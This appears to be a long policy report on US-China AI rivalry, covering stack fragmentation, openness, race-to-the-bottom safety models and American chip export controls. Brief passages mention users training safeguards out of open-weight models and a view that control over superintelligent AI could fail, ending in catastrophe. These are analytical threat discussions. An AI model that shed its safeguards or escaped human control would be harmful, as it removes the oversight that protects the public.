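# Geopolitical Rivalry and the Limits of Open, Inclusive AI

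## What is fragmenting, and what would open and inclusive AI mean?

States, above all the United States and China, are competing to lead in artificial intelligence (AI) and to avoid depending on each other for it. This geopolitical rivalry centres on general-purpose models, the programs behind services such as ChatGPT, which write, translate, program and reason across many subjects. A handful of companies, nearly all American or Chinese, build the frontier models, which are those at or near the highest capability reached so far. As governments protect their positions, AI has begun to fragment into national or bloc systems with separate suppliers, users, research links and rules. This fragmentation works against older hopes that AI would be open, so that outsiders could study it and build on it, and inclusive, so that people beyond the leading powers would share in it.

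Observers disagree about how far the division has gone. The opinion article *The geopolitical fragmentation of artificial intelligence* (Specht, 2026) called a Las Vegas trade fair in January 2026 the "formal end of global AI cooperation" and likened the new national policies to the enclosure of common land in the nineteenth century. Chatham House, a London policy institute, expects a slower and less certain change, in which the market becomes more fragmented but also develops more than two centres, as countries that fear dependence build up their own industries. Specht's verdict probably goes too far, because AI consists of several layers and can split at one while staying joined at another.

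### The layers of AI

Chips are the bottom layer of AI. American firms design most of the advanced ones, and factories in Taiwan and South Korea make them, as *Sovereign AI* (2025) notes. Stanford HAI's annual survey, the *AI Index Report 2026*, traces almost every leading AI chip to one Taiwanese manufacturer, TSMC. A split at this layer means two families of hardware, each with its own factories and software. Such a split is under way. American export controls (rules that require a government licence before a good goes abroad) keep the best chips of the American designer Nvidia out of China, so Chinese developers turn to Huawei instead. *Geopolitics of AI*, a running collection of estimates from the research group Epoch AI, puts Huawei's 2026 output of AI computing power at less than 4% of Nvidia's.

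In AI, "compute" means chips and the data centres that house them. *Sustainability-Constrained Workload Orchestration for Sovereign AI Infrastructure* (2026) describes a worldwide census of the AI chips that public cloud companies rent out. The census sorted countries into a "Compute North" with enough capacity to develop models, a "Compute South" that can mostly just run them, and a "Compute Desert" with almost no capacity. Even these categories make some countries look more self-sufficient than they are, since a foreign company may own the data centre and foreign suppliers may equip it. Data centres fragment along national lines when a government requires its data to stay on domestic machines, or when a cloud company turns away customers from a rival state.

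A model's weights are the numbers it learns in training, and anyone who has them can run and alter the model. Because weights are a computer file, distance and customs posts do little to stop them from spreading once a developer has published them. A split at this layer therefore requires a deliberate act, either by a developer who stops publishing or by a government that forbids publication or bans the use of foreign weights.

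Most users never have a copy of a model's weights. They use the model through an app or an application programming interface (API), which lets their own software send requests to servers that the developer or a partner runs. The operator can see which account sent a request and can refuse it, so it can cut off API access for a company or a whole country in a day, and restore it as quickly.

Research and talent are fragmenting more slowly, as some papers go unpublished and some researchers stay in their home countries. According to Stanford HAI, the United States still has more AI researchers and developers than any other country, but the number moving there has fallen 89% since 2017. Chinese work made up 41 of the 100 most-cited AI papers of 2024, up from 33 in 2021.

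Laws, standards and licences form the remaining layer. When they differ between markets, a model that is legal in one may be illegal in another, or its developer may have to maintain several versions. The European Union's AI Act, for instance, exempts open-source developers from some duties, an exemption absent from the voluntary commitments American companies made to their government in 2023.

Traffic on OpenRouter, a service that passes software developers' requests to many different models, shows how loosely these layers are connected. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) reports that eight of the ten models that handled the most text there in August 2026 had published weights, and seven of those eight came from China. OpenRouter carries only part of the world's traffic. Still, Chinese companies that cannot freely buy American chips were supplying models to an international marketplace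 while the chip trade was dividing.

Sovereign AI is a similarly loose term. It means AI capacity that a state can keep running without another state's permission, which is a matter of degree. *The Environmental Cost of Digital Sovereignty* (2026) adopts a scheme with four pillars (data, compute, models and norms) and places countries on a scale from full domestic control to "managed interdependence" for each. Specht is stricter and calls Europe's sovereignty an illusion as long as its chips come from abroad. The United States would also fail that test because it relies so heavily on a foundry in Taiwan, so the graded view is more useful.

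### From internal use to full openness

Openness also comes in degrees. *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (Solaiman, 2023) proposed six levels of access to a model. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a scientific assessment written for governments, uses a similar scale. Its steps are shortened below, with an example of full openness from *Reimagining Open Source and Openness in AI* (2026).

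| Form of release | What an outsider can do | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Internal use only | Nothing with the model itself | Flamingo (Google) |
| Hosted application | Type requests and read or view the results | Midjourney v7 |
| API access | Build the model into other software | Claude 4 (Anthropic) |
| API access with fine-tuning | Also train a customised version through the provider's service | GPT-5 (OpenAI) |
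| Open weights | Download the model, run it on private machines, inspect and retrain it | DeepSeek R1, Llama 4 (Meta) |
| Weights, data and code | Also retrace how the developer made it | OLMo (Ai2) |

Published research is separate from this scale, since a company can describe a method and release nothing else. A paper's usefulness to outsiders depends on the resources needed to repeat the work. *Democratising AI* (Seger, Ovadya and colleagues, 2023) recounts how Google researchers published a technique for imitating visual styles but withheld the code for fear of misuse. One person rebuilt it in 11 days on top of an open image model and released it for free. But few readers of a paper on a frontier model could afford to repeat the work, because leading models cost hundreds of millions of dollars to develop.

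The largest step on the scale is from API access to open weights. Someone who queries a closed model sees the output of a hidden procedure, which, as *How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference?* (2026) explains, may involve several models and processing before and after them. With open weights, the same person can compute the full set of probabilities that the model assigns to possible continuations of any text. The developer, however, permanently gives up control. It cannot recall the files, cut off a user or make anyone install a correction, and a determined user can train away the safeguards. This loss of control appeals to governments that depend on a foreign supplier, because the supplier's government cannot switch the model off either, but governments worried about misuse see it as a danger.

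Releasing a model's weights does not make it open source as programmers use the term. The Open Source Initiative, which maintains the standard definition, asks AI developers to describe their training data in detail, and Mozilla found that none of 16 notable open releases did so. In the lecture *Open Language Models*, Lambert (2026), a researcher who builds such models, contrasts the permissive licences of DeepSeek's models with the licence for Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot. Firms that sell access to Kimi K3 need a separate agreement once their revenue passes $20 million. Courts have tested few of these licence conditions.

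### How open publication narrowed

For decades AI was mainly a research discipline, and company laboratories published much as universities did. Google and Facebook gave away TensorFlow and PyTorch, software that most of the field came to rely on, and Google's engineers published the Transformer, the design behind today's language models. In 2017 the philosopher Nick Bostrom could still describe the leading developers as highly open, according to a 2024 Chatham House essay. The change became visible in 2019, when OpenAI at first held back the full version of its language model GPT-2, citing the risk of deceptive or abusive text at scale. It kept the weights of the successors GPT-3 and GPT-4 private, and in February 2023 it wrote that "we were wrong in our original thinking about openness". Critics suspected that the company was protecting its market value as much as the public.

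In October 2023, *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2023) listed seven companies with closed flagship models, among them Google, Amazon and Anthropic. Access to models never closed entirely. In 2022, more than a thousand volunteers had built BLOOM, a language model with public weights and data. When Meta offered the weights of its first LLaMA model only to approved researchers, someone leaked them within about a week. Meta published the weights of later versions itself, and Chinese developers have since become the main source of strong open-weight models. Across the field, though, secrecy has grown. Of the 95 notable models that Stanford HAI counted for 2025, 45 were available through an API, the most common form of release, and 80 came without their training code. In 2020, about as many models had open training code as had unreleased code.

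### Four meanings of inclusion

Seger and colleagues found that when companies spoke of "democratising" AI, they could mean any of four goals: wider use, wider participation in development, wider sharing of profits, or wider influence over governance. Development includes both adapting an existing model and building a new one, which differ greatly in cost. Who profits depends largely on who builds and sells AI. For a country outside the leading powers, inclusion therefore depends on whether its people can use advanced AI, adapt it, build it and have a say in the rules.

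Using an AI model requires a device, an internet connection, enough money and a provider willing to serve the customer. Adapting one to a neglected language or to a task such as drafting medical notes requires open weights or a fine-tuning service, some skill and a modest amount of compute. A Māori broadcaster in New Zealand has done similar work, building speech models for a language with almost no commercial market. Its licence leaves the recordings with the communities that provided them.

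Even most rich countries cannot build frontier AI. The United Kingdom is strong in research and has a public institute that tests advanced models, yet *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026) finds no frontier laboratory there. Google DeepMind is based in London but belongs to an American company. Britain's flagship public AI supercomputer, Isambard-AI, draws about 5 megawatts, while a single frontier training cluster draws 25 to 35 times as much.

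Nigeria shows how a country can use frontier AI without having much control over it. *Global AI* (Yadav, 2026) lists Nigeria among the markets with the largest and fastest-growing user bases for frontier systems, while the research, compute and investment behind those systems remain concentrated elsewhere. A Nigerian firm can run its customer service on an American model through an API, but it can change the model only as far as the provider permits, and nobody in the country trains a rival to it. The Nigerian government has no vote on the American rules that decide whether the service continues. Nigeria did nominate an expert to the panel that advised Bengio and colleagues, but the panel gave technical feedback and endorsed no policy. An open-weight model would let the firm make its own changes if it could buy or rent the chips.

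A say in the rules is the scarcest of these goods. Specht cites a United Nations estimate that 118 countries, mostly in the global South, lack meaningful representation in the forums that discuss AI governance. Giving people a say can also conflict with the other goods. Seger and colleagues argue that if the people affected by a technology prefer to keep part of it restricted, respecting their wishes means less access. Restricting access need not limit who benefits, however. If an AI system for discovering drugs could also be used to design poisons, a few licensed laboratories could run it while the medicines still reach everyone.

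### Who holds what in 2026

Compute is the most lopsided layer. Epoch AI estimated in October 2026, from customs records and production data, that 72% of the AI compute added since 2022 had ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, including chips that China makes itself, leaving roughly 18% for all other countries. Ownership is about as concentrated. Five American companies, Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle, held about 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. Individual sites differ as sharply in capacity. Huawei's data centre at Horinger in Inner Mongolia has about 7% of the capacity of SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the world's largest.

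Frontier AI development is concentrated almost entirely in the United States and China. A chart that Dror Poleg drew from Epoch AI's database, with data to August 2026, shows the two countries with nearly all estimated frontier training compute. Stanford HAI's wider count of notable models for 2025 gives the United States 50, China 30 and South Korea 5, with one each for Canada, France, Hong Kong and the United Kingdom. The American lead is clearer among the most capable models. Closed models from two American companies, OpenAI and Anthropic, hold the top ten places in the September 2026 capability ranking in Epoch AI's *Models*.

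The order reverses among open-weight models. According to The Decoder's *China captured the global lead in open-weight AI development during 2025*, 22 releases from five Chinese laboratories ranked above the best open American model late that year on a leaderboard based on users' votes. The only non-Chinese open model in the top 25 came from the French company Mistral. American companies have since become competitive again. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, measured how long before 3 December 2026 a commercially available closed model had first reached each open model's score. Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, the leading open-weight model, was 93 days behind, and Amazon's Ergo, the best American one, was 177 days behind. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 led overall.

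A three-month gap looks small beside a sevenfold difference in compute, partly because test scores measure how well a model answers, while compute also determines how many customers a company can serve and how many experiments it can run. Epoch AI estimates that China's six leading AI firms together earn about a tenth of the combined AI revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic. Raschka's comparison also omits unreleased models, so the best American and Chinese systems could be further apart than the public rankings suggest.

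## Why do states restrict a technology they say should benefit everyone?

In 2023 the American and Chinese governments both signed a summit declaration in favour of safe AI "for the good of all". Washington has since tightened its limits on the chips that China may buy, and Beijing has made rules about what chatbots in China may say. A government can want AI to benefit everyone and still restrict it without hypocrisy, because a technology may benefit every country and also change which of them can coerce the others. Nearly all the arguments for restriction are about coercion.

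### Relative gains and the security dilemma

If free trade in AI raised American output by 5% and Chinese output by 8%, both countries would be richer. But an American government that expected to confront China might still refuse the trade, because China could spend its larger gain on weapons and laboratories. Scholars of international relations call this a concern with relative gains. Jake Sullivan, then the American national security adviser, applied it to technology in September 2022, when he said that staying a couple of generations ahead in key areas was no longer enough and that the country needed "as large of a lead as possible". The Trump administration has used stronger language. *America's AI Action Plan*, the White House's official summary of its July 2025 strategy, begins with a "race to achieve global dominance" and ends with a promise to stop adversaries "free-riding" on American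 innovation. President Trump wrote in the plan's preamble that breakthroughs in technologies such as AI could "reshape the global balance of power" (quoted in Carvao, 2025).

For most technologies, keeping a rival from gaining a year or two would hardly justify giving up trade. The case for restrictions is much stronger if a small lead can grow by itself. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025) collects statements by people who expect this and calls their view the dominance doctrine. They expect that once AI systems can do most AI research, the country with the best systems will improve them fastest and widen its lead. It will turn that lead into military power, for instance through cyberattacks that disable a rival's nuclear forces, and can then make every other country give up its AI programme. If they are right, even a lead of a few months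 matters.

Under this doctrine, a person can also favour restricting the technology now and sharing it later. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher whom Amadori and colleagues quote, proposes that the United States first make sure it wins, then offer China non-interference and a share in the peaceful benefits of superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability). China would have to trust the United States to keep this promise, because by then nobody could enforce it.

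So far there is little public evidence that leads widen by themselves, and the best Chinese open-weight model is only about three months behind the closed models. The doctrine also depends on the winner keeping control of its superintelligence. Amadori and colleagues describe a second camp that expects equally fast progress but thinks control will fail, in which case the country that builds superintelligence first loses along with the rest.

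The political scientist Duncan Snidal showed in 1991 that relative gains matter less when more than two countries compete. An American company's refusal to sell AI in Indonesia does not deprive Indonesia of the technology if a Chinese company sells it there instead. The Trump administration accepts this reasoning for third countries. Its *2025 AI Action Plan* (AGORA, 2025) proposes exporting complete packages of American chips, models and applications to any state that joins an American "AI alliance". The plan calls failure to meet foreign demand an "unforced error" that would send customers to rivals. Concern about relative position thus leads the administration to restrict sales to China but promote them almost everywhere else.

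States may restrict AI out of fear, even if none of them seeks dominance. In a security dilemma, one state arms to protect itself, its neighbour sees a threat and arms too, and both end up less safe. Robert Jervis, who gave the idea its standard form in 1978, thought the dilemma was most severe when attack is easier than defence and when outsiders cannot tell defensive preparations from offensive ones. AI meets the second condition, since a satellite photograph of a data centre does not reveal whether its chips are used to serve customers or to search a foreign power grid for software flaws. Whether AI favours attackers is less clear, because the grid's owner can run the same search and repair the flaws. The security dilemma explains why states restrict AI, but it is a weaker argument that they should, because withholding chips gives the other side a reason to prepare for worse. Jervis's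 analysis therefore supports inspection and signals of restraint at least as much as it supports restriction.

### Military use

A government that believes AI makes armies more effective has reason to restrict it, even without a theory of dominance. The Action Plan says that advanced computing power enables "novel military capabilities" as well as economic growth, and it treats denying that power to adversaries as a matter of national security. It also warns of cyberattacks and of AI's help with chemical, biological and nuclear weapons. Because American models are ahead, it regards their dangers as a preview of what foreign adversaries will have.

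Military and civilian AI share most of their parts. Nick Bostrom, in *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (2017), thought it undesirable to publish the code of autonomous weapons and had heard nobody call for it. But basic AI research produces general methods that suit a wide range of tasks. Restricting a general method or a general-purpose chip therefore affects hospitals and schools as well as armies.

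The Action Plan is also less consistent on this point than it looks. It calls for denying China chips, yet it encourages American companies to publish open-weight models, which a Chinese military engineer can download as easily as a student in Lagos. The two policies are consistent only if chips are the limiting factor in military use. That is plausible for an operation that runs thousands of AI agents at once, but much less so for a small model that steers a drone or sorts intercepted messages.

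### Supply chokepoints

These motives would matter little if a state had nothing to withhold. *Weaponised interdependence* (Farrell and Newman, 2019) traces the power to withhold to the structure of trade and communication networks. These networks tend to grow around a few hubs, because newcomers connect to whatever is already well connected and because centralised services are cheaper to use. Businesses build the hubs for efficiency, but a government with authority over a hub can then watch what passes through it (the "panopticon effect") or shut others out (the "chokepoint effect").

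One of their cases is SWIFT, a cooperative near Brussels that carries payment instructions between banks. It carried its first message in 1977, and by 2016 it connected some 11,000 institutions in more than 200 countries, so a bank without it can hardly do business abroad. When the United States and its European allies agreed, they could use SWIFT both to watch payments and to exclude adversaries. The internet let the United States watch but not exclude. American agencies collected enormous amounts of data from companies at home, but they lacked the legal means to make those companies cut other countries off. A state therefore needs suitable institutions as well as a hub within its reach. The strategy hardly works in a market like oil, which has many sellers and no single point of control.

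This theory predicts fairly well which layers of AI states restrict. Edward Fishman argued in *Foreign Affairs* in April 2026 that a chokepoint requires a near-monopoly, not just market leadership. Nvidia has more than 85% of the market for AI chips, and the American government already had an export-licensing system it could use. API access provides both of Farrell and Newman's effects, because the operator sees the requests and can refuse them. Published weights provide neither, because no hub remains once thousands of people have copies.

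The leverage tends to weaken with use. Farrell and Newman expected targets to insulate themselves, citing ZTE, a Chinese telecommunications equipment maker. After the United States cut ZTE off from its suppliers in 2018, the Chinese government began to rethink the country's reliance on foreign chips. Targets can also retaliate. China refines roughly 90% of the world's rare earths, metals that many industries need, and Secretary of State Marco Rubio conceded in a June 2025 speech that it had "cornered the market". Farrell recalls the speech in Programmable Mutter's *The twilight of tech unilateralism*, a newsletter essay from that summer. Washington announced a "framework deal" with China the same month. In Foreign Affairs' *The Weaponized World Economy*, Farrell and Newman interpret the deal as the point at which the United States began to feel the kind of pressure it had long applied to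 others. The prospect of retaliation is a reason to restrict less, but a government that expects to lose its monopoly anyway has a reason to use it soon.

### What a race does to safety

Competition may also make the technology itself more dangerous. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents a small mathematical model of this effect, in which several teams try to be first to build a very powerful AI. Each team has a given capability and chooses a level of safety between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). A team's score is its capability minus its safety, and the highest score wins, so a team can improve its chance of winning by taking fewer precautions. The winner's safety level is also the probability that its AI works as intended. If the AI does not, the result is a disaster, with a payoff of 0 for everyone.

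A team values its own success at 1 and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is enmity. The team does not mind who wins when *e* is 0, and it finds a rival's success as bad as a disaster when *e* is 1.

Suppose that all teams know each other's capabilities. The leader wants to be careful, but if it is too careful the runner-up will find it worthwhile to overtake. Let *s* be the leader's safety and *d* its lead in capability. To overtake, the runner-up has to cut its own safety to just below *s* − *d*, and its expected payoff is then about *s* − *d*. If it lets the leader win, its expected payoff is *s*(1 − *e*). Overtaking pays when *s* − *d* is greater than *s*(1 − *e*), which is the same as saying that *s* is greater than *d*/*e*. The leader therefore settles on a safety level of *d*/*e*, or on 1 if its lead is at least as large as the enmity. A lead of 0.2 gives these results:

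| Enmity | Leader's safety | Chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 or less | 1 | 0% |
| 0.5 | 0.4 | 60% |
| 1 | 0.2 | 80% |

Armstrong and colleagues give the rule without these figures, but the figures are easy to check. At enmity 0.5, the runner-up would have to lower its safety to 0.2 to win, for an expected payoff of 0.2. Letting the leader win has an expected payoff of 0.4 × 0.5, also 0.2, so the runner-up gains nothing by reducing safety.

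The model draws each team's capability at random between 0 and a set maximum, so chance determines the size of the lead. With a maximum of 0.5, enmity at 1 and all capabilities known, the average risk of disaster is about 83% for two teams. It rises to 92% for five, because the best two are then usually closer together. If no team knows any team's capability, including its own, the risk with two teams falls to 75%.

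A government that restricts its rival's chips is trying to increase its lead, and in the model a longer lead allows more safety. But the restriction probably also increases enmity. If controls double the lead from 0.2 to 0.4 while resentment doubles enmity from 0.5 to 1, the leader's safety stays at 0.4. Armstrong and colleagues recommend lowering enmity by building trust, sharing discoveries or merging projects. They add that secrecy, which lowers risk in some of their cases, can make trust harder to build.

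The percentages are not forecasts. Armstrong and colleagues acknowledge that their model assumes equal enmity between all teams, excludes partial or fuzzy information, and does not show the race unfolding over time. The model also has no governments or customers, no team can raise its own capability or slow a rival down, and one winner takes the whole prize. Precautions only slow a team down, whereas in practice some safety work makes a product more reliable and easier to sell. The direction of the effects still holds despite these omissions, above all the finding that a narrow lead and strong hostility are dangerous together.

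### What openness changes

In a later essay on openness, Bostrom considered what happens to such a race if developers publish. He used "openness" mainly to mean releasing source code promptly and publishing research freely. He favoured it in the near term because code and ideas can serve one more user at almost no cost, so releasing them spreads existing techniques faster. He was less sure about the following years, because a company that cannot profit from a discovery may invest less in making the next one. Some incentives would remain, since firms also do open research to recruit good scientists, keep up with the field, or sell services that go with free software. On balance, he thought that a laboratory that published more of its basic research would probably speed up progress, and that faster progress would do more good than harm for some time.

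Bostrom's main objection to openness about code and science was that, in the long run, it could leave competitors closer together when AI approaches or passes human ability. If everyone has the same algorithms, more groups can work near the frontier. Suppose the leader needs six more months to build and test controls after finishing the rest of its AI. It can take that time if it is a year ahead, but if it is only a month ahead, it must skip the work or lose first place to a group that may be less careful. A close race also discourages any safety measure that makes a system slower or less capable.

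Openness also spreads control, which makes it harder for one company or a small group to keep the benefits of AI for itself. Elon Musk gave this as a reason for founding OpenAI. But Bostrom warned that many independent actors with advanced AI may fail to agree on limits, and that a single reckless one could do catastrophic harm if some future weapon is cheap to build and very hard to stop.

Open weights spread control less than he supposed, because most computing power is now in the United States. He expected open algorithms to make computing power more decisive and described it as fairly widely distributed, including between countries. A Kenyan company can hold its own copy of a model, but American companies have most of the machines that run models on a large scale.

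The balance between near-term and long-term interests depends partly on whose welfare counts. Almost 1% of the world's people die each year, so anyone who cares mainly about those now alive has good reason to want AI's benefits early. Those who give future generations equal weight will worry more about a catastrophe that prevents those generations from existing. Bostrom considered a compromise in which developers publish now and stop publishing when AI becomes dangerous. This would capture the early benefits, but a developer that can stop at any moment has not made a credible promise to share. He had few reservations about openness on safety techniques or a project's goals and governance. In the race model's terms, such openness can lower enmity without shortening anyone's lead.

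### Principles and interests in the official texts

The American, Chinese and European governments each justify their rules by appealing to principles. In the Action Plan, as AGORA reproduces it, the Trump administration asks for AI systems built with free speech in mind. It tells federal agencies to buy only from developers whose models are free of "top-down ideological bias" and to test Chinese models for censorship and Communist Party talking points. It also tells diplomats to promote rules abroad that reflect "American values" and "counter authoritarian influence". Company leaders more often speak of democracy. Amadori and colleagues quote Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, as writing that companies in the United States and other democracies need better models than China's "if we want to prevail".

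China presents AI as a shared asset. Its Global AI Governance Initiative of October 2023 affirms the equal right of all countries to develop and use AI, and opposes exclusive groups and technological monopolies that hold other countries back. A July 2025 action plan calls AI a potential "international public good". At home, rules in force since August 2023 require public generative AI services to uphold "core socialist values" and forbid content that incites subversion of state power or damages the country's image. Services that could sway public opinion must also undergo a security assessment. The principle of sovereignty connects the two positions. Under the 2023 initiative, suppliers should obey the laws of each country they serve, so countries can share the technology without agreeing on what people may say with it.

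The European Union's AI Act of 2024 focuses on the people AI systems affect. Its stated purpose is to support a working single market while protecting health, safety and fundamental rights. It bans certain uses, such as untargeted scraping of facial images to build recognition databases, and it binds foreign suppliers who sell in the Union. The Act restricts AI by use and risk, whereas American export controls depend largely on who the customer is and where. It exempts systems used only for military, defence or national security purposes, where rivalry between states is most direct.

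*Toward Responsible and Beneficial AI* (Du, 2025) found much the same division in documents from 2017 to 2024: a European model based on rights, an American one based on markets and a Chinese one centred on the state. Binding legislation made up 37.9% of the regulatory approaches Du counted in the Chinese texts. But counts like these measure vocabulary and cannot show whether officials believe what they write.

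A better test of a government's commitment to a principle is whether it keeps to the principle when doing so hurts its interests. Washington's support for open models serves its interests, because it wants to win back users from China. Chatham House's *Trump's AI Action Plan seeks customers, not partners* (2025) explains that Chinese open models appeal to countries that want more control over vital technology than a contract with an American provider gives them. Beijing's opposition to technological monopolies also serves its interests while Nvidia is the monopolist in AI chips, but China has kept its own hold on rare earths.

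Some of the restrictions hurt companies in the countries that impose them. Export controls deprive Nvidia, an American company, of sales in a very large market, so commercial advantage alone cannot explain them. Chinese content rules impose tests and paperwork on Chinese developers, which suggests that political control is a real priority for the party rather than a pretext. Europe's motives are harder to judge. The AI Act binds European firms too, but Europe has few frontier developers, and regulation gives it influence over a technology that it mostly buys from others.

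### Does it matter who is first?

Much of the case for restriction assumes that the first country to reach some level of AI wins. Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, disputes this in *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024). In his account, technologies with many uses change the balance of power through wide adoption, which takes decades. Germany led the chemical industry in the late nineteenth century, but the United States overtook Britain as the leading economy because it spread machine tools and interchangeable parts across many industries and trained large numbers of mechanical engineers. A century later, Japan led in parts of the electronics industry but did not overtake the United States, where computing spread more widely through the economy. Ding expects the advantage from AI to go to the country that gets it into ordinary firms and trains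 enough ordinary engineers to use it.

If Ding is right, keeping the newest model from a rival matters less than using AI well at home, and secrecy can do harm by slowing adoption. The Action Plan partly supports this view, naming slow adoption in large organisations, rather than a shortage of models, as the bottleneck. In 2025, Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, and Selina Xu raised a related fear that Silicon Valley's fixation on artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that matches people at most tasks, would let China get ahead in using existing AI.

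In Programmable Mutter, Farrell traced American chip policy to four beliefs: that competition with China matters more than anything else, that AGI is near, that whoever reaches it first will probably win, and that control of chips is America's great advantage. He doubted that AGI was near. Progress in 2026 has weakened the case for that doubt, but even if AGI is near, that would not by itself prove that whoever builds it first will win.

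One weakness in Ding's historical argument is that machine tools could not invent better machine tools. If AI takes over AI research, a lead could grow faster than firms and schools can adapt. Adoption also requires chips, because models need them to process every request. Controls that barely delay the best Chinese laboratory could therefore still slow the spread of AI through Chinese industry. Ding's argument does not settle whether chip controls work.

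Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who studies AI risk at Cambridge, objects to describing AI development as a race. *An AI race for strategic advantage* (Cave and ÓhÉigeartaigh, 2018) separated the risks of race rhetoric from those of an actual race, which include cut corners on safety and a higher chance of conflict. *The Most Dangerous Fiction* (Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2025) argues that the rhetoric is partly self-serving and self-fulfilling. Companies can use warnings of Chinese victory to argue against regulation and for public support. If the Chinese government keeps hearing of American plans for dominance, it has a reason to start racing, whatever it intended before.

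AI companies also tell this story to investors. Amadori and colleagues cite a pitch document in which Anthropic predicted that the companies with the best models of 2025 and 2026 would be too far ahead for anyone to catch up. The prediction helped Anthropic sell shares, but it could still be true. Ó hÉigeartaigh himself grants that AI may at some point let a leader keep its advantage indefinitely.

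His charge that the race is a fiction depends on what China is trying to do, and the evidence on that is mixed. Schmidt and Xu thought China was far less concerned than Silicon Valley with surpassing human intelligence. But Amadori and colleagues also cite a report that the chief executive of Alibaba, one of China's largest AI developers, has made AGI the company's primary objective. A company's ambition is weaker evidence of China's aims than a state programme would be, but American officials who already believe in a race are unlikely to make that distinction.

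## How do states restrict chips and computing power, and what has that achieved?

American officials who see AI as a race with China have put most of their effort into chips, for practical reasons. First, few companies can make them. Nvidia dominates design and TSMC dominates manufacture, and the supply also depends on the Dutch company ASML, the only builder of the machines that print the finest circuits. Second, chips are physical goods that have to cross borders with paperwork, unlike a file of model weights, and a company that wants ten times the computing power needs roughly ten times as many chips. Third, a chip's performance is listed on its data sheet, whereas there is no equally simple measure of what a model can do. Officials can therefore write a performance limit into a rule, and exporters can check their products against it.

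Chips are hard to control partly because, once they are installed, customers on another continent can use them remotely. For years, American rules hardly restricted this.

### How a chip control works

American rules grade a chip by its total processing performance (TPP). This is the number of operations it performs per second, in trillions, multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it handles. Nvidia's H200 performs about 990 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers, so its TPP is about 15,800. It handles 8-bit numbers twice as fast, which gives the same TPP, so a manufacturer cannot lower the score by quoting the chip's speed on numbers of a different length.

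An exporter needs a licence to send a chip above the threshold to China or another restricted country. The US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security decides on applications, and its review policy matters more than the licence requirement. Under a "presumption of denial", nearly every application fails. Under "case-by-case review", an application can succeed if the exporter meets set conditions. The department can therefore open or close a market by changing the review policy, without changing the threshold. The Compute Law Blog puts the maximum civil penalty at $374,474 per violation, but recent enforcement actions have reached hundreds of millions of dollars.

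Some controls depend on the customer instead of the product. The Entity List names organisations that need a licence to receive even ordinary American technology. Huawei has been on it since 2019, and Z.ai, one of China's leading model developers, since January 2025.

Since the United States manufactures few of the chips it wants to control, it also relies on the foreign direct product rule, which extends American export law to goods made abroad with American technology or equipment. TSMC uses American tools in its factories, so it needs an American licence to ship a controlled chip from Taiwan to Shanghai. In 2020 the first Trump administration used the rule to cut Huawei off from TSMC.

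### Closing gaps, 2022 to 2024

The US export rule of October 2022 covered only chips that had both a total processing performance (TPP) of at least 4,800 and a speed of at least 600 gigabytes per second in exchanging data with other chips. Nvidia soon offered Chinese customers the A800 and later the H800, which computed as fast as its best chips but exchanged data more slowly. DeepSeek built its V3 and R1 models on H800s (Jin, Kunievsky and colleagues, 2026, *U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem*).

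In October 2023 the Commerce Department dropped the connection limit. It added a test of performance per unit of chip area to stop sellers from evading the rule by replacing one large chip with several small ones. It also required licences for sales to companies headquartered in China, wherever the chips were going. Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *More Products and Countries Added to Export Restrictions on Advanced Chips* reports that the department extended the October 2022 controls on chipmaking equipment to 21 more countries under American arms embargoes. Nvidia then designed the H20, which stayed under the new limits but had fast memory, which helps in running trained models.

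| Nvidia chip | Approximate TPP | American rules on sales to China |
|---|---|---|
| A100 | 5,000 | Licence required since October 2022 |
| A800 | 5,000 | Free until the October 2023 rule |
| H800 | 15,800 | Free until the October 2023 rule |
| H20 | 2,400 | Free until April 2025, then by licence |
| H200 | 15,800 | Presumption of denial until January 2026, then case by case |
| B200 (Blackwell) | 36,000 | Presumption of denial |

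In December 2024 the US Commerce Department extended its export controls to high-bandwidth memory, the stacks of fast memory that sit beside an AI processor. Two Korean companies and one American company make nearly all of it. By then, Chinese factories could produce passable processors but had trouble obtaining the memory for them.

### The Diffusion Rule and third countries

All these rules targeted China and a few other adversaries. The AI Diffusion Rule, which the Biden administration issued in January 2025, would have covered the whole world. It was meant to stop China from getting chips through other countries and to keep most large data centres in the United States and allied states. Jenner & Block's *What's Next for the AI Diffusion Rule* describes its three tiers.

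| Tier | Countries | Access to advanced American chips |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 18 allies, including Britain, Germany and Japan | Almost unrestricted |
| 2 | Most of the world, including India, Brazil, Poland and Nigeria | Capped, with more for secure operators or after an agreement with Washington |
| 3 | China, Russia and other states under American arms embargoes | None |

The basic cap for a Tier 2 country was about 50,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips over three years, not counting small orders and imports by specially approved operators. That was about half the number xAI put into a single building in Memphis in 2024. An approved company from a Tier 1 country could exceed the caps, but it had to keep 75% of its AI computing power in Tier 1, so it needed three chips in the United States or an allied state for every one it installed elsewhere.

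The cap would hardly have mattered to Nigeria, which would have run out of money and electricity first. It mattered to countries that could afford to build on a large scale, such as India, Malaysia and the Gulf monarchies, which would have needed American approval to grow beyond a certain size. The tiers also split the European Union, placing ten members in Tier 1 and seventeen in Tier 2, although they share a single market. A state with good relations with Washington could be placed in the same tier as one that Washington distrusted. No Tier 2 country could have built sovereign AI on American chips beyond its cap.

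In April 2025 seven Republican senators opposed the rule, warning that it would drive buyers to "unregulated, cheap" Chinese substitutes, according to Jenner & Block. In May the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule and promised a simpler replacement. The announcement came just before 15 May, when exporters were due to start complying with most of the rule, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Tougher Export Controls, New License Exceptions Aim to Protect AI*.

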